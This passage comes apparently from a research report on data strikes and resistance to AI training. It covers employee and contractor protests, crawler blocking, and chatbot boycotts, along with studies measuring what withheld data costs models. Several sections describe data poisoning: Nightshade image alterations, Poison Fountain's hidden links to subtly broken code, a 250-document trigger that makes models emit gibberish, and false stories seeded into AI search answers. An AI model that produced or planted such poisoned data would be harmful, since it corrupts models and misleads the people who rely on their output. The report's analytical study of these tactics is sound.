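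The program stopped a few weeks later for a different reason. On June 18 Meta discovered that other employees could access the data it had collected, and its first attempt at a fix failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Meta paused the program on June 22 while it investigated (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). The protest probably won the June concessions, since Meta's memo responded to employees' complaints, but the security failure explains the pause more directly. The program was still suspended in mid-September, though Meta had not canceled it and indicated that taking part would be optional if it came back.

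None of these accounts describes anyone feeding false activity into the recordings. An employee could have clicked through menus at random, or saved the interesting part of a task for a 30-minute pause, and outsiders would probably never have learned of it. The employees whose resistance reporters documented were openly campaigning to stop the data collection. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any model on the recordings, so nobody outside the company could measure the effect of any false activity.

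A second dispute at Meta was about labeling work. In March the company created a unit called Applied AI, which grew to about 6,500 people, and moved many engineers there against their will. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* cites an estimate by the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz that 30% to 50% of engineers on core product, infrastructure and security teams had been sent to a group that labels data and gives feedback to models. The engineers called themselves draftees. One employee took over a livestream open to thousands of staff and asked the hosts to pass an insult to a senior executive.

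By late June Meta had reversed itself and told staff that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about the work, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), which relies on Business Insider. According to the same account, the unit existed to write coding problems that Meta's models could not yet solve.

The reports on Applied AI describe insults, low morale and engineers preparing for job interviews elsewhere, but not sabotage. If resentment and skill were enough to produce sabotage, it would be likely there, because the engineers were angry, understood how models learn, and would be hard to replace with ordinary labelers. Perhaps they were deterred because they had well-paid jobs to lose and their employer knew exactly who they were. An engineer who accepted the offer to leave the unit also withheld future data openly, without having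 to deceive anyone.

Meta's engineers wasted computing on a large scale, though their reasons had little to do with protest. After learning that performance reviews would take account of how many tokens they used, some ran AI tools just to raise their totals and look productive. Staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, though presumably much of that was for real work. Anyone who later trained a model on records of this activity would find pointless tasks mixed in with useful ones.

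### Cheating for pay

Most of Cox's article for 404 Media is about contractors who used AI to do their work for them. OpenAI relies on contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticize the chatbot's answers, and its contractor projects can include more than ten thousand people. Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, and two of them said people had lost their places for using AI this way. One said it happened "all the time". Another contractor admitted to having used AI and shared what they said was a termination letter, in which the employer raised problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

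Mercor, which two of the contractors worked for, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it finds using one. OpenAI declined to comment. The evidence for this practice is much better than the evidence for sabotage, because several workers described it and Mercor confirmed that it dismisses people for it. But the evidence doesn't show how common the practice is. "Tons" of people caught among thousands, as one contractor put it, could mean 1% or 20%.

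The contractor with the termination letter felt no joy in the work and said they had "just needed a little boost", but they weren't trying to change the job or damage the model. A labeler who has a chatbot write an answer wants the client to accept it and pay, so they have some interest in the answer looking good, and they need nobody to notice what they did. People on strike want the company to notice, since otherwise they put no pressure on it. A saboteur also hides but wants the answer to be bad, while someone cheating for pay would be glad if the chatbot's answer were better than a person's.

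Dismissals for AI use aren't evidence of a hidden labor protest, even when the dismissed workers have good reason to complain. Workers who cheat this way make no demands, and they stop when they find an easier way to earn the same money.

Cheating may still harm a model. Cox mentions "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text get worse and worse. But nobody has traced a decline in an OpenAI model to these contractors. Lambert also describes academic results in which preference data from models performed about as well as human data, which makes a large effect less certain. Even if the model isn't harmed, the buyer didn't get the human judgment it paid for, and the work was possibly done by the model it was trying to correct.

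In June 2025 Sam Blum reported for the magazine Inc. on internal documents about work that Scale AI, a large data-labeling company, did for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to the documents, contributors flooded the project with what Scale's staff called spam, including gibberish, wrong information and text written by chatbots. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before any data reached a customer. The same month Business Insider reported that Scale had left working documents open to anyone with a link, including a list of contractors suspected of cheating.

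Gibberish has the same simple explanation as a polished chatbot answer, though it might look more hostile. If a platform pays for a submission before anyone reads it closely, typing nonsense is the fastest way to earn the fee. Blum's report is good evidence that a lot of bad data was submitted. How much of it reached Google is disputed, and the reporting didn't establish any effect on Google's models.

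*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that between 33% and 46% of the crowd workers in its study had used a language model to do their task. The researchers hired 44 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize abstracts of medical research papers. They combined keystroke records, which show whether someone typed a summary or pasted it in, with a classifier trained to recognize text from ChatGPT. The sample was small and chatbots do the task easily, so the estimate shouldn't be applied to crowd work in general. The summaries also weren't training data for a commercial model.

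A follow-up paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), suggests that many of these workers weren't knowingly cheating. The researchers estimated that around 30% of workers used a chatbot when given no instructions about it. That share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use one and made it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste. Mercor's contractors can't easily claim they didn't know, because their contracts prohibit it.

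### What surveys of workplace sabotage measure

A Fortune headline said that nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI. The figure comes from a 2026 survey by Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In the survey, the share was 29% among all workers and 44% among Generation Z, roughly those born after 1996. If that many people were corrupting training data, the few cases reporters have found would be a tiny fraction of the total.

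But the survey counts acts such as refusing to use AI, which can obstruct a company's AI plans without corrupting any training data. An accountant who ignores the company's new chatbot and keeps using a spreadsheet could be among the 29%. At most, the accountant is withholding training data, because the chatbot's developer receives fewer examples of the questions accountants ask. Even that matters only if the developer trains on customers' conversations, which many business contracts forbid.

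Writer also benefits commercially when executives worry that their staff are resisting AI, since it sells companies help with introducing the technology. The figure may still be accurate, but the word "sabotage" deserves some suspicion, because "29% of workers avoid or obstruct their company's AI" would have alarmed fewer executives.

The survey suggests that discontent is widespread and that many people, especially young people, are willing to admit to acting on it. Employers who plan to record their staff should probably take that seriously, because people who already avoid a company's AI may not want to help train it. The survey can't provide a rate of data sabotage. To estimate that, researchers would have to ask people whose work trains models about specific acts, such as choosing an answer they believed was worse.

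When Cullen and colleagues asked a narrower question in an experiment, a much smaller share, about 7.5%, said they would lower the quality of their work under monitoring. Even a badly written report damages a model only if someone trains the model on it.

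## What have users, artists and website owners done?

Most people whose writing, pictures or chats train AI get no pay for it, and few have anyone to bargain with. Some fear for their livelihoods, as many labelers do. Others object that companies took their work without permission, credit or payment, and a few want to damage AI because they think it is dangerous. Website owners have mostly tried to keep their pages out of training data. Some chatbot users have moved to a competitor, and artists and activists have posted material meant to make models trained on it perform worse.

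### Blocking the crawlers

AI companies gather web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. A site owner can ask a crawler to stay away by naming it in a public text file called robots.txt. Site owners have used these files since the mid-1990s, mainly to manage search engines. The file has no legal force of its own, and a crawler can ignore it.

OpenAI announced the name of its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023, and the New York Times blocked it the same month. The Times was negotiating with OpenAI and considering a lawsuit, which it filed that December. Nick Vincent, who co-wrote *Data Leverage*, described the block as preparation for a data strike in *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023). People at the Times worried mainly that OpenAI would use the paper's articles to compete with it. This resembles a worker's fear of training a replacement, except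 that a newspaper can sue or license its whole archive.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly other sites followed. It audited 14,000 web domains that supply three public collections of training text, and counted a site's text as restricted if the site completely barred a crawler run by any of five AI developers or two web archives. In the year to April 2024, the restricted share of all tokens rose from about 1% to 5–7%. On the largest and best-maintained sites it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45%.

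These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because a page counted as restricted even if it barred only OpenAI. In C4, one of the three collections, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from large sites, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Anthropic and 4.1% for sites that barred Meta.

Newer counts depend heavily on which sites they include. Search Engine Journal reports that 79% of 100 leading news sites in the US and Britain block at least one training crawler. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, covers about 500 publishers. About 49% of them block at least one AI crawler, and 38% block GPTBot. Among popular sites of all kinds, Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7% bar AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% bar all bots. (Zyte sells web-scraping services, so it has a stake in the subject.)

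According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 60% of reputable news sites bar at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Crawlers that obey these restrictions are therefore left with a higher proportion of misinformation sites, and developers would have to filter the data more carefully to compensate.

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that 30% of scrapes by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, according to Digiday. TollBit has a commercial reason to publicize this, and the figure probably includes bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question rather than to collect training data. Sites can go further and block the bots they recognize, but some bots pose as human visitors.

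Individual artists often can't use even robots.txt, the basic way to ask crawlers to stay off a site. Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like it, but many artists didn't know how to use it or had no control over the file because another company hosted their site.

Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a publisher's readership. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared newspapers that had blocked the crawlers with others that hadn't yet or never did. Visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of a block. Data that counted only human visits showed a similar drop, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often, so fewer readers thought to visit them. Six weeks seems fast for this, since a block doesn't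 change models already trained on a newspaper's articles. The main sample also had only 30 newspapers, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Some publishers removed their blocks in 2024.

Others made an exception for a company that paid. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) names the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde among newspapers that admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing deals and block others. For these publishers, blocking was part of a negotiation over money. OpenAI more likely paid for access to fresh news and protection from lawsuits than for general knowledge, since researchers have found that models lose little general knowledge when their developers obey opt-outs.

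Blocks also affect people who have no part in the dispute. On the website Techdirt, Tori Noble argues that automated copying also serves journalists, researchers and archives, and that publishers who shut out bots are closing off the open web. The IPTC figures partly support this concern. The crawler that publishers block most often belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive both academics and AI companies use, and about 11% of publishers block the Internet Archive.

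### Deleting answers on Stack Overflow

Only a site's owner can edit its robots.txt file, so people who write on someone else's site need another way to withdraw their work. In May 2024 Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions for free, announced a deal that gave OpenAI access to its content. Some users tried to delete their answers in protest, but the site restricts deleting useful ones. Ben Humphrey, a game developer, replaced several highly rated answers with a protest message instead. Moderators restored the originals within an hour and suspended Humphrey's account for seven days.

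Stack Overflow argued that answers belong to a shared body of knowledge and that removing them hurts everyone who relies on it. Contributors had also granted an irrevocable license for others to reuse their answers. The protesters replied that the license requires credit to the author, which chatbots seldom give. Both sides had a point. Even if the license allows it, agreeing to help other programmers for free isn't obviously the same as agreeing to train a commercial product.

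The protest had almost no chance of keeping data from OpenAI, because Stack Overflow stores earlier versions of every answer and for years anyone had been able to download copies of the whole site. Defaced answers would mainly have hurt programmers looking for help.

Users could still refuse to write new answers, and Stack Overflow couldn't reverse that. But activity on the site had already fallen as programmers took their questions to chatbots, so a quiet strike would have been hard to distinguish from loss of interest.

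### Switching chatbots in early 2026

Chatbot users can also take their data elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's Claude models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which would end its federal contracts and stop government contractors from working with it. Anthropic refused, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on February 28. A boycott called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. According to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*, its supporters also objected to agencies such as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement using similar AI tools. They were complaining about what OpenAI did with its products, rather than how it had obtained its data.

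Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the analytics company Sensor Tower. On February 28, US users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. Two days later, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

These comparisons make the movement look bigger than it was. A jump in removals doesn't show what share of users left, and on March 1 ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily US users than a week earlier. Claude's daily US users grew by 12%, 5% and 8% on three successive days, or about 27% in total. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio held in the US, Claude's gain equaled less than half a percent of ChatGPT's users.

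QuitGPT claimed more than 2.5 million participants, but FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only pledged to quit or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been under 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile market had already fallen before the dispute, from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so some of those who left in March would probably have left anyway.

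None of these figures measures how much training data moved. Canceling a subscription reduces OpenAI's revenue immediately, but it reduces the company's data only if OpenAI was training on that person's conversations. Vincent's *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026) discusses the dispute without endorsing a campaign for or against any company. It argues that switching now takes users little effort, because chat histories are mostly text and easy to export. It also advises people to refuse, by default, to let any AI company train on their chats.

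Someone who follows both pieces of advice and moves from ChatGPT to Claude gives Anthropic money but withholds data from both companies. That person would have to leave Claude's training setting on to contribute data to a competitor in the sense used in *Data Leverage*. There seem to be no public figures on how many users turned this setting on or off.

### Images that mislead a model

Artists can't take a picture back once others have copied it. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free tools, Glaze and Nightshade, that artists can use before posting a picture. Both change the pixels in ways that people barely notice but that affect what a model learns.

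Glaze is a tool that protects an individual artist's style. Someone can imitate an artist by further training an existing image model on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. If the artist has treated those pictures with Glaze, the model learns a different style from the one people see. In tests reported in *Glaze* (2023), the tool disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it. The researchers warned that people could still copy a style from older, untreated pictures, and that later techniques might defeat the protection.

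Nightshade is meant to damage a model for everyone who uses it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, explain that even a very large dataset can be poisoned because any one subject appears in very few of its images. In a widely used dataset of 600 million images, more than 92% of subjects each had fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker has to outweigh only the images of the chosen subject and of closely related subjects.

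The researchers first tried a crude method, attaching captions about dogs to pictures of cats. This took 500 to 1,000 examples to work, and a developer could easily filter them out because the captions didn't match. A picture of a dog treated with Nightshade still looks like a dog to a person, but a model extracts the features of a cat from it. Fifty treated pictures were likely to make the image model Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow when asked for a car. The damage spread to related subjects, so an attack on "fantasy art" also affected dragons. After 250 attacks on different subjects, the model could no longer produce meaningful images.

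These results are impressive, but the 50 treated pictures were mixed with far fewer ordinary ones than they would be if a company trained a model from scratch. The researchers attacked Stable Diffusion XL by training it further on newly collected images. Companies do update models this way, but the tests don't show that Nightshade has harmed any company's model outside the laboratory.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that finds and removes these alterations. It learns what they look like from publicly available examples, estimates the change made to a new picture and subtracts it. The University of Cambridge reports that LightShed detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy. The researchers conclude in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that Glaze and Nightshade offer "only a false sense of protection". They said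 they wanted to warn artists and encourage better tools.

Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, told MIT Technology Review in July 2025 that they still served as a deterrent. Shan thought most artists understood that the protection was temporary, and that each obstacle made working with artists more attractive to companies. The Glaze team had responded more combatively to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, arguing in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023) that it had little effect for artists whose work the model hadn't already learned well. That argument doesn't apply to LightShed, which works differently.

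*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) finds that ordinary image models can now remove the protection artists add to their pictures. It also notes that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture, while someone who has saved a copy can wait for a better removal tool.

An artist who alters a picture with Nightshade to keep it out of the training data still succeeds if a company detects the alteration and discards the picture. The artist fails if the company removes the alteration and trains on the picture anyway, though the company could then hardly claim it didn't know the artist objected.

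### Poisoned text

Poison Fountain, a project that appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to place hidden links on their pages so that AI crawlers collect corrupted text, mainly computer code with errors. The Register reported on it on January 11. According to Futurism's summary of that report, an unnamed source involved in the project said that the people behind it work for major US AI companies. Neither article identifies these people, so the claim depends on that source's word.

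The project's stated aim is to damage AI systems. Its website cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species". The source told The Register that regulation couldn't stop a technology already available worldwide, so only "weapons" were left. A licensing deal might satisfy a newspaper, and a promise to ask permission might satisfy many artists, but neither would address this objection.

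When atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* to Hacker News, a forum for programmers, many commenters doubted the project would work. Several said that AI companies already test whether new data improves a model and discard what doesn't. Another commenter posted a sample of the code to show that the errors could be hard to spot. The sample set the Earth's radius about 1,000 kilometers too high and subtracted a satellite's altitude where it should have added it. A careful reader could find both mistakes, but few people would check every constant in a long program.

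These are opinions from anonymous commenters, none of whom reported training a model on the text. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model. The project's supporters can point to research, described in Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025), in which 250 documents were enough to make models of different sizes produce gibberish after a particular trigger. That is a much narrower task than making a model worse at programming in general.

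If the poisoning did work, it would first harm people who relied on the faulty code, including people who had nothing to do with building AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of this kind of collateral damage.

Activists have had visible success in getting false stories into AI search answers. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it began, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Members often posted the false story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. In June, AI answers on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Vance had died and had also fatally infected President Trump. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes this partly to the activists and partly to the AI mixing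 up several sources.

Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That was too soon for either company to have trained a new model on it, so training probably had little to do with it. AI search tools look up web pages when someone asks a question, so they can repeat a new falsehood without any change to the underlying model.

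## How much does withholding data hurt a model?

A developer loses little when strikers withhold data that resembles what everyone else supplies, but it can lose much more when the strikers are the only people who know a subject or a language. The direct evidence on data strikes comes mostly from film recommendations. For language models, researchers have measured the effects of leaving out part of the training text.

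### A simulated strike against a film recommender

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes by retraining a recommender without the ratings of randomly chosen users, in groups ranging from 0.01% to 99% of all users. They used two datasets from MovieLens, a public collection of star ratings for films. The smaller had 1 million ratings from 6,040 people, and the larger had 20 million ratings.

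Every simulated striker deleted all their past ratings but could still use the site as a guest, seeing films ranked by average rating. The researchers compared this with a boycott, in which the same people also left the site. They did not simulate a strike in which people stop rating films but the company keeps their old ratings. Such a strike would presumably do less harm at first and mainly affect recommendations of new films.

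Accuracy here means the share of the films each person had rated four or five stars that the recommender put at the top of that person's list. With all the data, it was 77.4% on the smaller dataset. A strike by 30% of users lowered accuracy to 76.7%, while a boycott by 30% lowered it to 53.9%, mainly because the site can't recommend anything to people who have left.

Ranking films by average rating, with no personalization, loses 1.4 points, so the strike's 0.7-point loss removed about half the benefit of personalization. By one estimate the researchers cite, personalization was worth $1 billion in revenue to Netflix. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced accuracy to that of a method from 1999.

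The larger dataset held up better against a 30% strike:

| Benefit of personalization lost | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

With 20 million ratings, the strike mostly hurt the strikers themselves, who had given up their personalized lists. This part of the result probably doesn't apply to chatbots, which can answer most questions without knowing anything about the user's past.

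A strike by people with something in common mostly reduces accuracy for others like them. When half the horror fans struck, accuracy fell by 0.24% for the remaining horror fans and by 0.03% for everyone else. Such a strike could drive horror fans to a competitor, but it may also put off the people organizers most want to recruit.

### Giving the data to a competitor

In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated users who give their data to a small rival of a technology company. They tested two recommenders, an image classifier and a toxic-comment classifier. For each, they measured how far the rival's performance rose from a low-data baseline toward that of a company with all the data.

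| Task | Participation needed to get 50% of the way | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest recommendations | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Film ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Image classification | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Toxic comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

(The classification datasets don't record who supplied what, so for those two tasks the percentages refer to examples rather than people.)

Deleting the same data from the large company added little. With 30% participation, it closed at most another 5% of the gap. For the recommenders, the table's results cover only people who had given the rival their own data. A newcomer with no history would still get generic recommendations.

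Both simulations tested recommenders or small classifiers of their time. Vincent and Hecht noted that the language model GPT-3 might be too expensive to retrain repeatedly for a study. People who want to help a rival chatbot developer also face the problem that the rival needs a lot of computing power as well as data.

### Diminishing returns in language models

Language models also gain less from each additional piece of data. Researchers usually describe this with a scaling formula:

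loss = E + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. E includes the full formula's term for model size, which is constant here. Researchers estimate B and β by training many models.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28 in 2022. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data from a published figure and got about 0.37. The later estimate is probably better, because the original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

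If a strike removes a random 30% of the tokens, the data term, B / D^β, grows by a factor of 0.7^(−β), or about 11% on the first estimate and 14% on the second. But this term is a small part of the total loss. Chinchilla, the model that gave this scaling law its name, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under either set of estimates, the strike would raise Chinchilla's loss by less than 1%.

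The developer could make up for this with a larger model. By the full formula, Chinchilla would need to be between 50% and 80% larger. Training would take only 4% to 25% more computing, because the larger model would have less text to process. To double the data term, strikers would have to remove at least 85% of the text. (People who alter their data in a coordinated way may need far fewer participants.)

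The formula's main weakness here is that it treats all tokens as interchangeable. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model could lose almost all its ability to answer questions about Norwegian tax law while the average barely changed. Real withdrawals also aren't random. Longpre and colleagues found that crawler restrictions were concentrated on the largest sites.

### When no other data fills the gap

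If a random 30% of programmers stop answering questions about the programming language Rust, a model can still learn from the other 70%, but if everyone who knows Rust stops, the model has to rely on whatever other text teaches it about programming. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much difference this makes. They were studying filters that keep dangerous knowledge out of models, but their experiments also resemble a strike by specialists.

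In one experiment, they trained chess models without some or all of the examples of how players respond to check. They compared models that were equally good at predicting other moves, and found that the odds of a legal response followed a simple rule:

odds after withholding / odds with all examples = (f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of examples that remains, and τ is how much the rest of the data teaches about the skill, relative to the skill's own examples. In the better chess models, τ was about 0.015. Take a position where a model with all the examples gives a legal response 90% of the time, which means odds of 9 to 1:

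| Examples withheld | Chance of a legal response |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 30% | 86% |
| 97% | 29% |
| All | 12% |

A partial strike does little even within a single subject, and if just 3% of the examples get through, a near-total strike loses much of its force. Weaker models had a τ of about 0.15, and the same calculation gives them a 54% chance with no examples at all. The damage from a complete withdrawal therefore grows as models improve. (The rule fitted chess closely and recall of capital cities fairly well, but most of the other skills needed extra adjustments.)

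The same researchers removed 97% of the Rust documents from the training text of a model with 7 billion parameters. The model then predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an equally advanced model trained with them. On a set of programming tasks, 18% of the first model's programs compiled, compared with 45% of the second's.

Further training quickly narrowed this gap. When Marosi and Antal put the Rust documents back and continued training, the model made up half the difference in predicting terms with 2.1% of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. They also describe earlier work by Rathi and Radford, who filtered medical text out of the training data for smaller models. There too, filtering did more damage to larger models, but further training on less than 0.2% of the original number of tokens reversed the damage.

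Even if strikers open a large gap in a model's performance, the developer may need only a modest archive or a few specialists willing to sell their work to close most of it. Each seller then weakens everyone else's position, as happens to workers who own their data individually in the model by Cullen and colleagues.

A model may depend more on purchased data when the knowledge doesn't follow from anything it has already learned. In another test, the researchers left statements of countries' capitals in the training text but didn't train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the capitals' names. When they later trained it to predict them, it needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list of capitals as the real one. The scrambled list conflicted with other text, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty of learning a new fact. Still, general progress in AI probably does little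 to help a model learn a particular firm's undocumented habits.

### What opt-outs have cost language models

Many website owners have withdrawn their text by blocking crawlers. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages from sites that barred AI crawlers as of January 2025. Those pages made up 8% of the tokens. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.8 without the pages and 42.5 with them. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, it was 42.6.

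Copies on other sites explain part of this. After the researchers removed the sites that had opted out, documents containing passages that matched New York Times articles were still about three-quarters as common as before. Differences are also hard to detect in small models. On one test of common sense, both models scored about 20%, which is what they would get by guessing among five answers. Larger models memorize more, so withholding data might hurt them more.

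The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues added the blocked medical pages late in the training of a model that had already processed 1.6 trillion tokens. The model's score rose from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions from biomedical research and from 44.5 to 46.9 on claims about public health and science. But a model with much less training didn't improve on the biomedical questions. The blocked medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion from news sites, so the larger effect may partly reflect the amount of text.

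Opt-outs may matter more for obscure facts. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of a quiz whose answers may appear on very few websites, dropped every question that relied on a site with AI opt-outs, which removed 30.4% of the questions. This suggests that opt-outs cover far more of the niche facts people ask about than a loss of 8% of tokens would imply, though it doesn't show that models would get those questions wrong.

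A Norwegian project tested the effect of withholding a large part of a language's published writing. After publishers demanded compensation, the government asked the National Library to find out how much their work contributed to AI. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compared 7-billion-parameter models trained with and without publishers' books and newspapers. Among models trained from scratch, the one with this material scored 6.7% higher on average. Some of the gain may have come from foreign-language text, which the researchers also added to keep the mix of languages constant.

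The difference became very small when training started from Mistral 7B, a model already trained mostly on English. Perhaps the model's general ability made up for the missing Norwegian text, or its original training data already included similar material. The developer hasn't said exactly what was in that data.

After seeing the results, some rights-holders objected to the public release of models trained on their newspapers, and the researchers excluded about 1 billion of the 40 billion words in the smaller dataset. New models trained without those words performed about as well as the earlier ones.

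### What can replace withheld data

A developer can keep using copies made before a strike. Common Crawl obeys a site's restrictions when it visits, but it keeps pages it has already collected if the site adds restrictions later. The developers of the language model described in *Apertus* (2025) applied newer opt-outs to old crawls, but most strikers can't count on developers doing this. *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* adds that a strike can't revoke a permanent license or completely prevent copying. Old data is a good substitute for new data when the knowledge changes slowly and somebody wrote it down. It doesn't include recent events, and it includes tacit skills only if somebody recorded people using them.

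Developers can replace withheld data on tacit skills as long as some capable people will sell them more. They can also buy data on recent knowledge, but someone still has to attend the meeting or use the new machine to get it. A group that includes nearly everyone with that access therefore keeps its bargaining power. For example, a community with scarce data on a language or subject can pause its releases, which *Flywheels and Bargaining Power* calls a "selective embargo".

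Synthetic data, meaning examples written by models, can rephrase and recombine what a model already knows, which is often enough for ordinary written answers, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has given the model. *SIMA 2* (2025) shows how a developer can combine synthetic data with human skill. Most of the training data for this game-playing agent was recordings of people playing, including their keyboard and mouse movements, which are hard to put into words. Google's Gemini models added descriptions and reasoning to the recordings. The agent might still have been able to learn the movements another way.

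Models can also practice on tasks that a program checks automatically. This might weaken a strike by Rust programmers considerably, since a compiler and tests can reject bad code without their help. Practice can even produce skills that no person has written down, but only if a program can check whether the model succeeded, and a compiler can't check whether a nurse has calmed a frightened patient.

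A model also can't learn from practice what a town council decided yesterday. A chatbot can look that up without new training, and sites block AI search tools less often than training crawlers. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 6.0% of sites barred the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity, and 9.5% barred Common Crawl. But if the only reporter who covers the council stops publishing, the chatbot may have nothing to look up.

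## Can rules or payments make strategic contributors answer honestly?

A developer that still needs human contributors can try to make honesty their best option by changing how it uses their answers to build a model or how it pays them. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they think. Most research in this area deals with people who each act alone, and groups that coordinate are harder to handle.

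### Planning for people who game a rule

In the simplest case, people want something from a finished system. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the example of school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But parents who learn this can fill the attic with books that nobody will read.

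Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant then decides whether to spend money or effort altering their own data to get in. Jury wants the rule to give the right result for each person's original data. Because Jury moves first, it can work out how people will respond and design the rule accordingly.

Suppose a data vendor wants labelers whose true score on a screening test is at least 70. Passing is worth 1 to an applicant, and memorizing enough leaked questions to gain one point takes time worth 0.1, so applicants will add at most 10 points to their scores. If the vendor sets the passing score at 70, people with true scores in the 60s also get in. If it raises the passing score to 80, only people with true scores of 70 or more will reach it, and the vendor hires exactly the people it wanted.

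Raising the passing score works only if everyone games the test. An honest applicant with a true score of 75 who memorizes nothing now fails, while someone with a true score of 72 who memorizes 8 points' worth of answers passes. If the honest applicant memorizes answers too, they have to spend 0.5 to get a result they would have had without spending anything if nobody cheated. The vendor could keep the passing score secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues point out that such rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the results.

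The vendor also needs to know roughly how much people want to pass. If passing is worth 2 rather than 1, applicants will add up to 20 points, and a bar of 80 again lets in people with true scores in the 60s. Some error is tolerable, though. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how hard gaming was for the spammers and there was only a little gaming.

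A computer can quickly find a nearly optimal rule when the cost per point is simple, as it is here. Hardt and colleagues prove that with more complicated costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve.

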